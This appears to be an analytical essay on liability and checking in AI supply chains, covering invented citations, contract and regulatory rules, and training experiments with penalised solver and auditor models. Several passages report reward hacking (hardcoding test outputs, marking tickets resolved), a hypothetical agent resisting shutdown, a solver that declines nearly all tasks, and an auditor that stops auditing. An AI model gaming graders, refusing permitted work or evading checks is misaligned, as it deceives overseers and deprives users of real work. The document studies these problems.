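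Buyers can do a simple first check on a task by having a model attempt it many times. A task that the model never completes may be impossible, and the model learns nothing from one it always completes. Some interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This check doesn't distinguish real successes from attempts that fooled the grader, and several interviewees considered those false successes the main quality problem.

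Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* gives examples, informed by work on Google's Gemini models, of faults in the environments vendors build. Some are shortcuts that teach the model to game the grader. If a grader rewards a customer service agent for changing a ticket's status to "resolved", the agent learns to change the status without solving the customer's problem. If a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, the agent learns to write the expected results into the program. Other faults penalise good behaviour, as when an agent loses points for acting on old records returned by a simulated sales database.

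Auriel W advises developers to read records of the model's attempts and, if more than 5% fail because of the environment, to fix the environment before concluding that the model is at fault. This is easier than checking human ratings, because a buyer can rerun software and see where it breaks. Auriel W names no vendors. The environments' faults could result from inexperience as easily as from deliberate corner-cutting, and a buyer that sees only the broken product can't tell which.

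### A reading list that nobody checked

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included nonexistent novels attributed to real authors such as Isabel Allende. The list was in a supplement from King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and inserts to newspapers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), a freelancer had used AI to produce the supplement without telling King Features. He admitted that more than half of the books were fake and that he hadn't double-checked the AI's work (Fortune, 2025).

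King Features and the newspapers could all have looked up the titles. King Features evidently relied on its strict AI policy and on the freelancer to follow it. In a statement quoted by Popverse, the Sun-Times said that its circulation department had licensed the supplement and that its editorial team hadn't reviewed it. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* quotes a vice president at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, who said the company had never reviewed King Features' inserts because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. The Inquirer's newsroom wasn't involved either.

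Looking up the books on a list takes a few minutes. Suppose this costs a newspaper $20 in staff time, and printing a list of fake books does $10,000 worth of damage. The check is then worthwhile if the chance that the list is fake is more than 0.2%. A newspaper that trusts its supplier completely puts this chance at zero, so it sees even a very cheap check as a waste of money.

The freelancer lost his work with King Features. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, the Sun-Times said it wouldn't charge subscribers for the edition, so it gave up revenue because of a mistake made two contracts away. Both newspapers were also embarrassed, and a contract can't easily pass that harm down to a supplier. The freelancer told the Inquirer that other people would be judged for his shoddy work.

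### Invented citations in a shared brief

The same failure occurred between two law firms in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a case in the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area. This case is documented in more detail because the lawyers had to explain themselves under oath. Ellis George and K&L Gates jointly represented a woman suing her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there turned it into a draft.

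The lawyers each relied on someone else to check at least some of the citations. The associate verified the cases from his own research but believed that Ellis George had already verified those in the outline. The lawyer who wrote the outline assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check them. A K&L Gates partner presumed that the citations would be checked before Ellis George filed the brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

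K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training, but this didn't keep out AI-written text from its partner firm. Similarly, a data vendor that monitors its workers' screens can't see whether a supplier used AI to produce the finished work it sends.

The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, discovered the problem because the brief impressed him and he looked up its sources. He emailed the firms about two sources he couldn't confirm. Later that day they sent a new version without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors, and they still didn't mention AI. Telling the firms which faults he had found let them fix only those. OpenAI's reviewers avoid this risk by withholding their reasons.

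He struck the brief and refused the client's request for documents, although she had done nothing wrong. He ordered the firms, not the client, to pay the insurer $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the matter and $5,000 went towards the defence lawyers' costs of nearly $25,000. He did not penalise individual lawyers, because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised.

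K&L Gates argued that it deserved no penalty because it hadn't used AI, had no reason to doubt a trusted partner and hadn't signed or filed the brief. The special master still held both firms liable for the full amount, so the insurer could collect all of it from either one. If only the firm that used AI had to pay, the other would have less reason to check the work it receives, like a vendor that can pass every fine down to its workers.

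The financial penalty alone is a weak incentive. Suppose a full check of the citations costs a firm $1,500 in staff time and the firm expects to pay half of a $31,100 penalty. The check pays for itself only if there is at least a 10% chance that the brief contains invented cases and the court notices. A firm that trusts its partner would consider this chance much smaller. The special master put more weight on the lost motion and reasoned that lawyers will avoid undisclosed AI use if it can lose their clients' cases. This makes clients bear part of the penalty, though most of them can't check a citation themselves.

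### Deloitte's partial refund

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to research that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. As the Associated Press reported that October, a corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

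The errors came to light because an outside reader knew the field well enough to doubt them. Deloitte could have checked the references before delivery, and the department could have checked them before publication. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed, which may explain why the refund was only partial. Taxpayers bore the rest of the cost, including the time officials spent on the correction.

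A partial refund is a weak deterrent when discovery depends on a reader happening to notice the errors. Suppose a consultancy saves A$20,000 by not checking a report, but would have to refund A$100,000 if errors were discovered. Skipping the check saves money on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Bad publicity also deters a large firm like Deloitte, but it would matter less to a small, little-known consultancy.

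### Promises to check more

Chicago Public Media told 404 Media that it was changing its policy to require its own editors to oversee such content, and the Inquirer said it was looking at ways to vet supplements better. In *Lacey*, the lawyer who had used AI assured the special master that neither he nor his colleagues would do it again. These statements of intent came from people under public scrutiny and don't show that anyone checked more a year later.

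A newspaper may find such a promise as hard to keep as a vendor would, because once suppliers become careful, editors find few faults and their reviews look like a waste of time. Records of how many inserts editors read and how many faults they found would show whether the new policy lasted.

Courts can encourage checking by being more lenient with people who admit errors. The *Lacey* order cites *United States v. Cohen*, in which the court found no bad faith after a defence lawyer volunteered that she couldn't verify the citations in a colleague's brief. In *United States v. Hayes*, a court sanctioned a lawyer who gave a misleading answer about where his citations came from. A lawyer who finds an error after filing therefore has some reason to report it, but may still stay silent if they expect nobody to notice. Arlen and Kraakman recommend a similar approach for firms.

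### Why a rising number of court cases is hard to interpret

The *Lacey* order noted in May 2025 that courts were dealing with AI misuse more and more often. By the end of that year, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions from around the world involving material that AI had invented. It is tempting to conclude that penalties don't work, but the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

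recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented citations × share of those that courts catch and record.

The example below uses invented numbers for two years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with invented citations | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with invented citations | 200 | 400 |
| Share that courts catch and record | 20% | 50% |
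| Recorded cases | 40 | 200 |

Recorded cases increase fivefold, even though lawyers who use AI have become half as likely to file an invented citation. Penalties might have caused that improvement, and without them there might have been even more cases. Recorded cases could also fall while the problem grew, if AI tools began to invent citations that were harder to spot.

Penalties can also raise the count, because after a well-publicised sanction judges and opposing lawyers have more reason to look up citations, particularly if the other side may have to pay their costs. The count also includes some decisions in which the court found an invented citation but imposed no sanction. Some cases involve people who represent themselves. They have no licence or professional reputation to lose, so their behaviour reveals little about whether penalties deter lawyers.

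A better test would be to randomly sample filings from courts with harsh and mild penalties, before and after the penalties changed, and look up every citation. Court filings are mostly public, and a citation is either real or invented, so this would be much easier than a similar study of data vendors, whose work is confidential and whose reviewers often can't tell who wrote an answer.

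## Contract clauses and laws that send duties and penalties down the chain

The court in *Lacey* decided who should pay only after the firms had filed a false brief. Contracts and laws can assign liability in advance, and how they assign it determines which party gains most from checking the work.

### Five contract tools

A warranty is a promise about the work. For example, a data vendor might warrant that people wrote every answer in a batch without using a chatbot. If that is false, the vendor owes the developer compensation, so it has a reason to check its workers. But the developer has to show that the vendor broke its promise, which it can rarely do without checking the batch too.

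An audit right lets a buyer inspect the seller's records or premises, or test the product, usually at the buyer's expense. In the inspection game, cheaper inspections reduce gaming. A right to see the seller's records can make inspections much cheaper, but it doesn't help a buyer that never uses it.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain events, often claims by outsiders. If a hospital sues an application firm over bad advice from the firm's chatbot, an indemnity from the model's developer could make the developer pay. The developer then has more reason to test the model, and the application firm has less. A full indemnity from a party that can afford it passes on the whole loss, which is a pass-through share of 100%.

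A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another. OpenAI's business terms from November 2023 limited most claims to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose an application firm pays $50,000 a year for a model, and a fault in the model makes the firm liable to its own client for $400,000. Under such a cap, the firm can recover at most $50,000 from the developer, or 12.5% of its loss. The cap weakens the developer's incentive to prevent large losses and strengthens the application firm's.

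Flow-down requires a contractor to impose the same duty or penalty on its own suppliers. Each supplier then answers to the firm directly above it and gains a reason to check its own work. The buyer at the top usually can't sue a distant supplier because the two have no contract. The contractor in the middle keeps a reason to check its suppliers' work only if it remains liable for losses it can't recover from them.

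### Three versions of one government clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, combined several of these tools in clause 552.239-7001. It rewrote the clause twice in 2026, mostly in response to contractors' complaints.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, responsible for every "service provider" subject to the clause. This term covered any firm that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if it was not a subcontractor. A small company that sold an agency a chatbot would have been responsible for the large developer of the underlying model.

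In June, GSA asked for comments on a new version in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new version divided suppliers into four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. A developer designs or trains the model, an operator hosts and runs it, an integrator adapts it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product to government users. Each role had its own supplementary clause, and a firm with several roles could receive several.

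The prime contractor had to use due diligence in choosing and overseeing all these firms. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that it could show due diligence either by passing the duties on to suppliers by contract or by getting attestations, which are suppliers' statements that they have met the requirements. Attestations are easier to obtain than new contract terms, but their reliability depends on the suppliers that sign them.

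GSA issued the final version on 28 September. The last column of this table includes the main changes described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Any firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
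| Prime contractor's duty | Answer for their compliance | Choose and oversee them with due diligence | Use best efforts to vet and oversee them |
| Suspension of the system | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage the agency fills in | Up to 25% of the affected order |

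Under both drafts, the contractor was liable for removal costs only if an agency ended the contract because the system failed the "Unbiased AI Principles". An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow these principles, which include truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The March draft gave the contractor no chance to fix the problem first, but the June draft required the government to give written notice, a chance to fix the problem and an explanation of its decision.

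The cap leaves part of the loss with the taxpayer. Suppose an agency ends a $1 million order and spends $600,000 on removing the system. The contractor pays at most $250,000 of this, leaving the agency to pay at least $350,000. If better testing cut the chance of termination from 5% to 1%, it would reduce the contractor's expected removal costs by $10,000. The contractor probably has stronger reasons to test, because it also wants to keep the rest of the order and win future ones.

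GSA also revised how much a contractor must promise. The March draft required "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, but the June draft required the contractor to ensure that the model was truthful. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that no available model can guarantee accurate answers. An absolute promise makes a contractor pay for errors that no check would have prevented, so it may raise prices without making anyone more careful. The final version requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

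### Providers that won't negotiate

The strongest objection to the drafts came from firms that build on other companies' models. The Coalition, a trade association whose members sell to the government, argued that neither passing the terms down to model providers nor getting attestations from them would work. Major model providers sell on standard terms that customers can't change, and they don't sign an attestation for each customer's contract. GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms between the government and the prime contractor, but it can't change the contractor's agreement with a provider.

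A contractor could therefore owe the government more than it could recover from the firm at fault. If the contractor in the example above owes $250,000 and can claim only $50,000 from its model provider, it pays the other $200,000 itself. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the provider may not know it's supporting a federal contract.

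This arrangement isn't obviously bad, because under the theory of passing penalties down, a middle party that can't pass on a penalty keeps its full incentive to inspect. But the theory assumes that the middle party can find the fault by paying for an inspection. An integrator can test a model's answers, but it can't see the training data or how the provider runs the model, and statistical audits miss some kinds of model substitution. If the integrator can't detect a fault, it can only find another provider, charge the government more or stop bidding.

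The problem is even clearer with models that anyone can download, because the contractor may have no contract with the developer. PSC (2026), another trade association, told GSA that flow-down duties for the developers of such models were unworkable. According to FedScoop, Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data rather than depend on who built the model.

GSA gave only a general public reply to its critics. A spokesperson quoted by Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, said the agency was using their feedback to clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. GSA answered them more directly in the final text, which now flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia wanted. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor can also use a supplier's existing audit and certification documents to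 show diligence, as the Coalition had requested.

These concessions reduce paperwork but do little to settle who is responsible. The Coalition had also asked for protection when a provider refuses to cooperate, but Legal 500 warns that contractors may have to meet the requirements even if they don't control the model. A duty of best efforts suggests some leniency, but the clause still holds the prime contractor responsible for carrying it out. It isn't clear which would prevail if a provider refused.

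Existing certificates may also cover the wrong thing. A security certificate can show that a provider controls access to its servers, but usually not whether it has swapped the advertised model for a cheaper one. A contractor could therefore collect all the right documents and still know little about the answers the government gets.

The Coalition also suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of approved ones. The federal government has far more bargaining power than a small integrator, and it would negotiate once instead of leaving hundreds of contractors to try separately. However, contractors might treat a place on the list as proof of quality and stop testing the models themselves.

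### Who has a reason to check

The March and June drafts gave the government the right to test a contractor's system at any time with its own benchmarks, and the final version keeps a right to run automated assessments. Testing may be the most useful part of the clause because it lets the government find faults without relying on anyone in the middle of the chain. The drafts also let the government keep its questions secret, which makes it harder for a provider to use the advertised model only for the test. The June draft required more disclosure if the government cited bias as its reason for acting against a contractor.

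A contract that gives an agency the right to test doesn't require it to do so. An agency that pays for benchmarks and keeps finding nothing wrong is tempted to stop testing, just as a vendor whose workers are all honest is tempted to stop checking them. A contract could counter this by requiring a minimum number of tests a year and publication of the totals.

Reporting duties can also discourage monitoring, because a contractor that doesn't look for violations will have fewer to report. The June draft required a contractor to tell the government within 72 hours about any known failure to follow the clause. The Coalition complained that this would cover even trivial paperwork errors. The final version limits the duty to material violations and starts the 72 hours when the contractor has actual knowledge of one, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

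Arlen identified this problem in corporate crime, where a firm's own monitoring produces evidence against it. The duty to vet and oversee subcontractors partly offsets this problem, since a contractor that never checked them would struggle to show best efforts. A separate law, the False Claims Act, makes firms liable for knowingly false claims for government money and counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Neither rule rewards a contractor for finding a violation that nobody else would have discovered.

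Some duties depend on information a contractor may not have. For example, a contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially worsens a model's performance or weakens its safeguards. The Coalition pointed out that a contractor often learns about a change only if the provider publishes release notes. A contractor could run the same questions every week and compare the answers. But the deadline starts when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that tests often has more to report than one that doesn't.

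Privacy rules can also make checking harder. The June draft required contractors to stop their staff and suppliers from viewing government data, which included the model's answers, during normal operations. The Coalition noted that consultants have to read those answers to do their work, and asked whether the rule also banned human review for safety or accuracy. A developer of a data-rating product faces a similar conflict, because limiting who can see users' conversations leaves fewer people able to notice when a rating makes no sense.

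### What the final clause leaves out

The final clause applies only if the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause generally excludes models that contractors use in their own internal systems. A consultancy that used a chatbot to write a report for an American agency, as Deloitte did in Australia, would therefore usually fall outside the clause. The agency would have to rely on other contract terms and on someone checking the report's references.

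The clause also does little about gaming in the data chain. It ties duties to government data, which protects that data well but leaves out suppliers that shaped the model before the government bought it. For example, a vendor whose workers rated answers while a model was in training would not normally handle government data, so the flow-down terms wouldn't apply to it. If those workers copied their ratings from a chatbot, the effect on the government would be indirect and hard to trace.

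The final clause also leaves some doubt about which suppliers it covers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that GSA deleted the definitions of the four roles. Mondaq adds that the text still mentions the roles, and that it's unclear whether GSA will issue new supplementary clauses for them.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a policy that departs from an agency's usual regulations for a whole group of contracts. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation after another round of public comment. By early December it had been in force less than seven weeks, too short to learn whether agencies use their testing rights or contractors inspect more. Counts of reported violations will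 be as hard to interpret as counts of court cases.

### Cooperation along the chain in the EU

GSA leaves a prime contractor to persuade its suppliers, while Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act puts some duties on suppliers directly. The Act places most obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on the system's provider, which is normally the firm that develops it and sells it under its own name. Another firm becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

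Under the EU AI Act, a recruitment company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A large company can therefore avoid this duty with a line in its terms of use. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models.

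Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components, tools or services. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This partly answers the Coalition's objection, because suppliers have a legal duty to agree to some terms. The provider's duties also cover how it prepares its training data, including labelling, so it has a reason to ask data vendors how their workers produced the labels.

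The penalties still fall mainly on the provider. Under the version of the EU AI Act adopted in 2024, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). The list of breaches that carry this fine doesn't separately include the duty to make a written agreement. A supplier that refuses to sign may therefore risk less than the provider that needs its help, although member states can set further penalties.

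The documentation duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

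### Liability to people who are harmed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People who suffer injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume these things in some cases.

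A victim can claim from the manufacturer of the whole product or of the defective component that caused the problem. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other under national law. A manufacturer can't escape a victim's claim by blaming its supplier, and a contract can't remove the victim's rights. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the loss, so it has a reason to check both the component and the supplier's finances.

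In an unusual exception for small software firms, the directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small company that supplied a defective software component, and makes that waiver binding. The three-party example suggests why this could be sensible. A small supplier can't pay much anyway, and a manufacturer that knows it will bear the whole loss has more reason to inspect the software before using it. But the supplier has less reason to be careful unless it fears losing the customer.

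Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. This discourages companies from hiding inspection results, but not from skipping inspections. Liability doesn't depend on what the manufacturer knew, so ignorance is a poor defence. But a record of faults that a company found and ignored could help a victim prove a defect, so Arlen's concern remains.

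The directive doesn't cover many of the failures in AI supply chains. It doesn't provide compensation to businesses, or to anyone whose only loss is financial, so it wouldn't help a developer that bought gamed ratings or a department that paid for invented references. It's also uncertain whether a file of training labels counts as a component, because information as such isn't a product under the directive.

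### Supervision as a duty in British finance

British financial regulators require firms to supervise their suppliers even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's outsourcing rules, a bank that hands an important function to another company remains fully responsible for it. The bank must be able to assess the supplier's performance, and the supplier has to give the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. The rules would cover a bank that outsourced such a function to a firm using a language model, though they aren't specific to AI.

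The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, also expects a bank to accept important subcontracting only if the subcontractor grants equivalent rights of access and audit. Banks may share audits or use outside certificates, but they shouldn't assume that a certificate is enough. A bank can face a penalty for failing to supervise a supplier, which is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommended.

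In practice, penalties often follow a visible disaster. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a technology company in the same corporate group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in 2022, partly for managing the outsourcing badly. TSB had already paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. The case shows that the regulators make the bank pay when its supplier fails, but not whether other banks then inspected their suppliers more often.

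The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 for failing to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. A personal fine gives the manager responsible for monitoring a direct reason to do it. The Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to insure against its fines or to pay those it imposes on their employees, which blocks two ways of passing the penalty to someone else.

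## Training experiments in which the penalised party is an AI model

A regulator can fine a bank's manager, but a language model owns nothing, so a fine for its shortcuts falls on the company that owns or uses it. The model will behave as before unless someone changes it, so deterrence depends on how the fine leads to that change.

### How a penalty reaches a model

A model can be penalised through its training, its instructions or its memory. Training has the most lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. A penalty is a deduction from the score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Seven are honest and score 1, while a check catches the model cheating on the eighth and gives it −1. The average is 0.75, so a training method that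 compares each score with the average makes cheating less likely. If the model cheats on all eight attempts and they all get the same score, every score equals the average and the model doesn't change.

A company can also describe a penalty in the model's instructions, but the penalty lasts only as long as that text stays there. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry the record of a failed check into its next task, but resetting its memory erases the record.

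Most firms in a supply chain can't retrain the models they use. A vendor that rents access to a closed chatbot can rewrite its instructions or switch to another, but only the developer can retrain it. A fine on the vendor changes the chatbot only if the fine also hurts the developer, perhaps through lost sales, and the developer then changes what it rewards in training. The vendor can't recover any of the fine from the chatbot, so it bears the loss unless its contract with the developer says otherwise. In the three-party example, a vendor that bears the loss keeps its full incentive to inspect.

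Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe how American law could apply to these companies. A company whose AI agent harms someone may be liable for choosing the agent carelessly or supervising it badly, and the agent's provider may be liable for a defective product. They add that a principal who wants to correct an agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do.

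### Kolt's argument and a reply

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that assumption. Profit shares, fines, prison and disgrace work on people because people care about money, freedom and reputation. AI agents don't value these things by default, and giving them these values could backfire. An agent that cared about its own bank balance would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's money, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, since AI agents often do bad work because they can't do the task, not out of disloyalty as a human agent might.

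In legal scholarship that Kolt cites, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey reply that a penalty can deter a robot if its designers build the cost of the penalty into its algorithm. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira add that AI companies care about their reputations and could train their agents to take reputation into account.

Training doesn't require an agent to own or want anything. Agarwal and colleagues say that a reward gives a model an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and they don't claim that the model thinks about rewards. On this reading, the economics of deterrence can apply to a model if training moves its behaviour towards whatever scores best. Experiments can test whether it does. Kolt's point about competence is harder to answer, because a penalty can't make a model solve a problem beyond its ability and can at most teach it to decline.

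### Other differences from human workers

Copies of a model tend to fail together. If 1,000 people each do one task and each has an independent 5% chance of gaming it, a developer that buys the results gets about 50 gamed answers. If one model does all 1,000 tasks and has a 5% chance of having learned a shortcut for them, the developer usually gets no gamed answers and occasionally gets 1,000. The average is 50 in both cases. Because copies share any shortcut the model has learned, the developer learns very little from their agreement. But a few inspections can reveal a habit that affects every answer, and retraining can correct every copy at once.

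Models also work fast, and Kolt notes that monitoring becomes costly when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. An agent might finish thousands of tasks before a reviewer has read one, so a later penalty can't prevent the damage. A buyer can avoid this only by holding the work back until someone has checked a sample.

Limited liability may prevent a vendor from recovering more than $3 from a worker, but it does not apply to training scores, so a developer can deduct any number of points from a model's score. In principle, this makes Becker's low-cost combination of rare checks and very large fines possible again.

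The monitor may be another copy of the model it checks, or a closely related model trained on similar data. Kolt warns that AI monitors have the same weaknesses as other AI agents, and that a monitor's failure could do more harm if people have come to rely on it.

### Training a programmer and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues turned their model of paid auditors into an experiment. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that writes computer programs. One copy, the solver, received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined. The other, the auditor, saw the problem and the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The researchers had their own tests, so they knew which programs were correct.

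They also gave each outcome a value to the person overseeing the training. The table compares these values with the default training rewards.

| Outcome | Value to the overseer | Solver's reward | Auditor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.05 for silence, 0 for a test |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
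| Wrong program, missed | −1 | 0.1 | 0 for silence, −0.15 for a test |
| Solver declines | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

An auditor that wrote an invalid test lost 2 points.

One of the eight reward profiles was the default. Of the other seven, one raised the solver's penalty for getting caught from 1 to 1.8 and another cut it to 0.4. Two rewarded the solver more for declining, and three mainly changed the auditor's rewards.

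Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, a controller chose a profile, trained the solver for 75 steps with the auditor fixed, and then trained the auditor for 75 steps with the solver fixed. It then measured the value of the pair's work on other tasks. The controller favoured profiles that had recently produced good results but kept trying the others. Agarwal and colleagues switched profiles because gradual learning generally does not settle into the mixed equilibrium of their inspection game, so they wanted rewards that could change as the two models changed.

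The experiment compared this method with three others. The first trained the solver alone and rewarded it only for correct programs. The second kept the default rewards throughout. The third, called fixed binary, trained both models with rewards of only 0 or 1 and no penalties.

With the switching rewards, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all answers on tasks held out from training. The rate ended at 59.8% with the default rewards, 60.8% with the binary rewards and 62.2% when the solver trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8% with the switching rewards and 84.0% with the binary rewards.

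### Better programs or fewer programs?

Much of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer some problems. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to answer every problem, it failed on 58% of the held-out tasks and 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The original model's rate of wrong answers on LiveCodeBench was also about 85%, so training seems to have done little to improve the solver's programming on new problems. A larger share of the programs it chose to submit were correct, but skipping hard problems raises that share even if the solver's programming doesn't improve.

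The solver chose well which problems to skip. When forced to answer tasks it would have declined, it failed 86% of the held-out ones and 99% of the LiveCodeBench ones. A rough calculation from these failure rates suggests that it declined about a third of all the held-out tasks and a little over a quarter of all the LiveCodeBench tasks. Open refusals can help a buyer, who can then send the task elsewhere. The result also fits Kolt's point, since the training changed what the solver did about problems it couldn't solve.

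Declining also had drawbacks. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with switching rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with binary rewards, and its work had a lower total value than the original model's. This is partly because the overseer values a wrong program that the auditor catches at 0.5, five times as much as a refusal, so a solver that guesses in front of an alert auditor can outscore an honest one. A buyer for whom checking is expensive might value a refusal more than a wrong program that gets caught.

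A model can also achieve a low rate of wrong answers by declining nearly every task. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for declining. It learned to decline 97.5% of the held-out tasks and every LiveCodeBench task, so it submitted almost no programs, whether correct or wrong.

### What produced the improvement?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 30 percentage points to the adaptive choice of rewards, but their comparison doesn't establish this because they trained each method only once. The margins of error they report for the held-out tasks reflect the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs, so a second run might give a different result. The gap is large enough that chance alone seems an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

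The methods also differed in whether they rewarded refusals. The solver trained alone and the one trained with binary rewards scored 0 for both refusals and wrong answers, so training gave them no incentive to refuse. All eight profiles in the switching method rewarded refusals.

The controller also hardly distinguished between the profiles. It used each one between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, which is close to taking turns, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Weighted by how often the controller used each profile, the solver's average reward was about 0.17 for declining and 0.02 for a wrong program that the auditor missed. Under the default profile, both were 0.1. With the average rewards, a solver would do better to decline any problem it had less than a 16% chance of solving, even if nobody audited it. The main comparison doesn't include a run with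 those averages held fixed or one that switched profiles at random, so either might have worked as well as the controller.

Most of the gain came from training the solver rather than the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. The starting solver and auditor produced an average value of −0.05 per task. The final solver averaged 0.18 with the starting auditor and 0.21 with the final one.

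### Did harsher penalties reduce auditing?

In the inspection game, a larger penalty lowers the equilibrium inspection rate. In one training run that looks like an example of this, the solver lost a point under the fixed default rewards whenever the auditor caught it, and the auditor eventually stopped auditing. In a check partway through training, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time.

When the auditor flagged nothing, the solver had no reason to decline a problem. If the auditor catches every wrong program, a solver with the default rewards should attempt a problem only if its chance of success is above 55%. If the auditor catches half, the threshold is about 38%. If it catches none, the solver should attempt every problem, because a wrong program earns the same 0.1 as a refusal and the penalty for getting caught never applies, however large it is.

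Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor wrote fewer tests because correct programs became common. This is plausible for the training tasks, but about 60% of answers to the held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, so a competent auditor would have had plenty of errors to catch. The auditor's rewards suggest another explanation. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the auditor's tests catch 30% of these, raise false alarms on 10% of correct programs and are invalid 5% of the time. Writing tests then loses about 0.03 points per program, while writing none earns 0.02. An auditor this inaccurate would therefore score higher by writing no tests, even though most of the programs are wrong.

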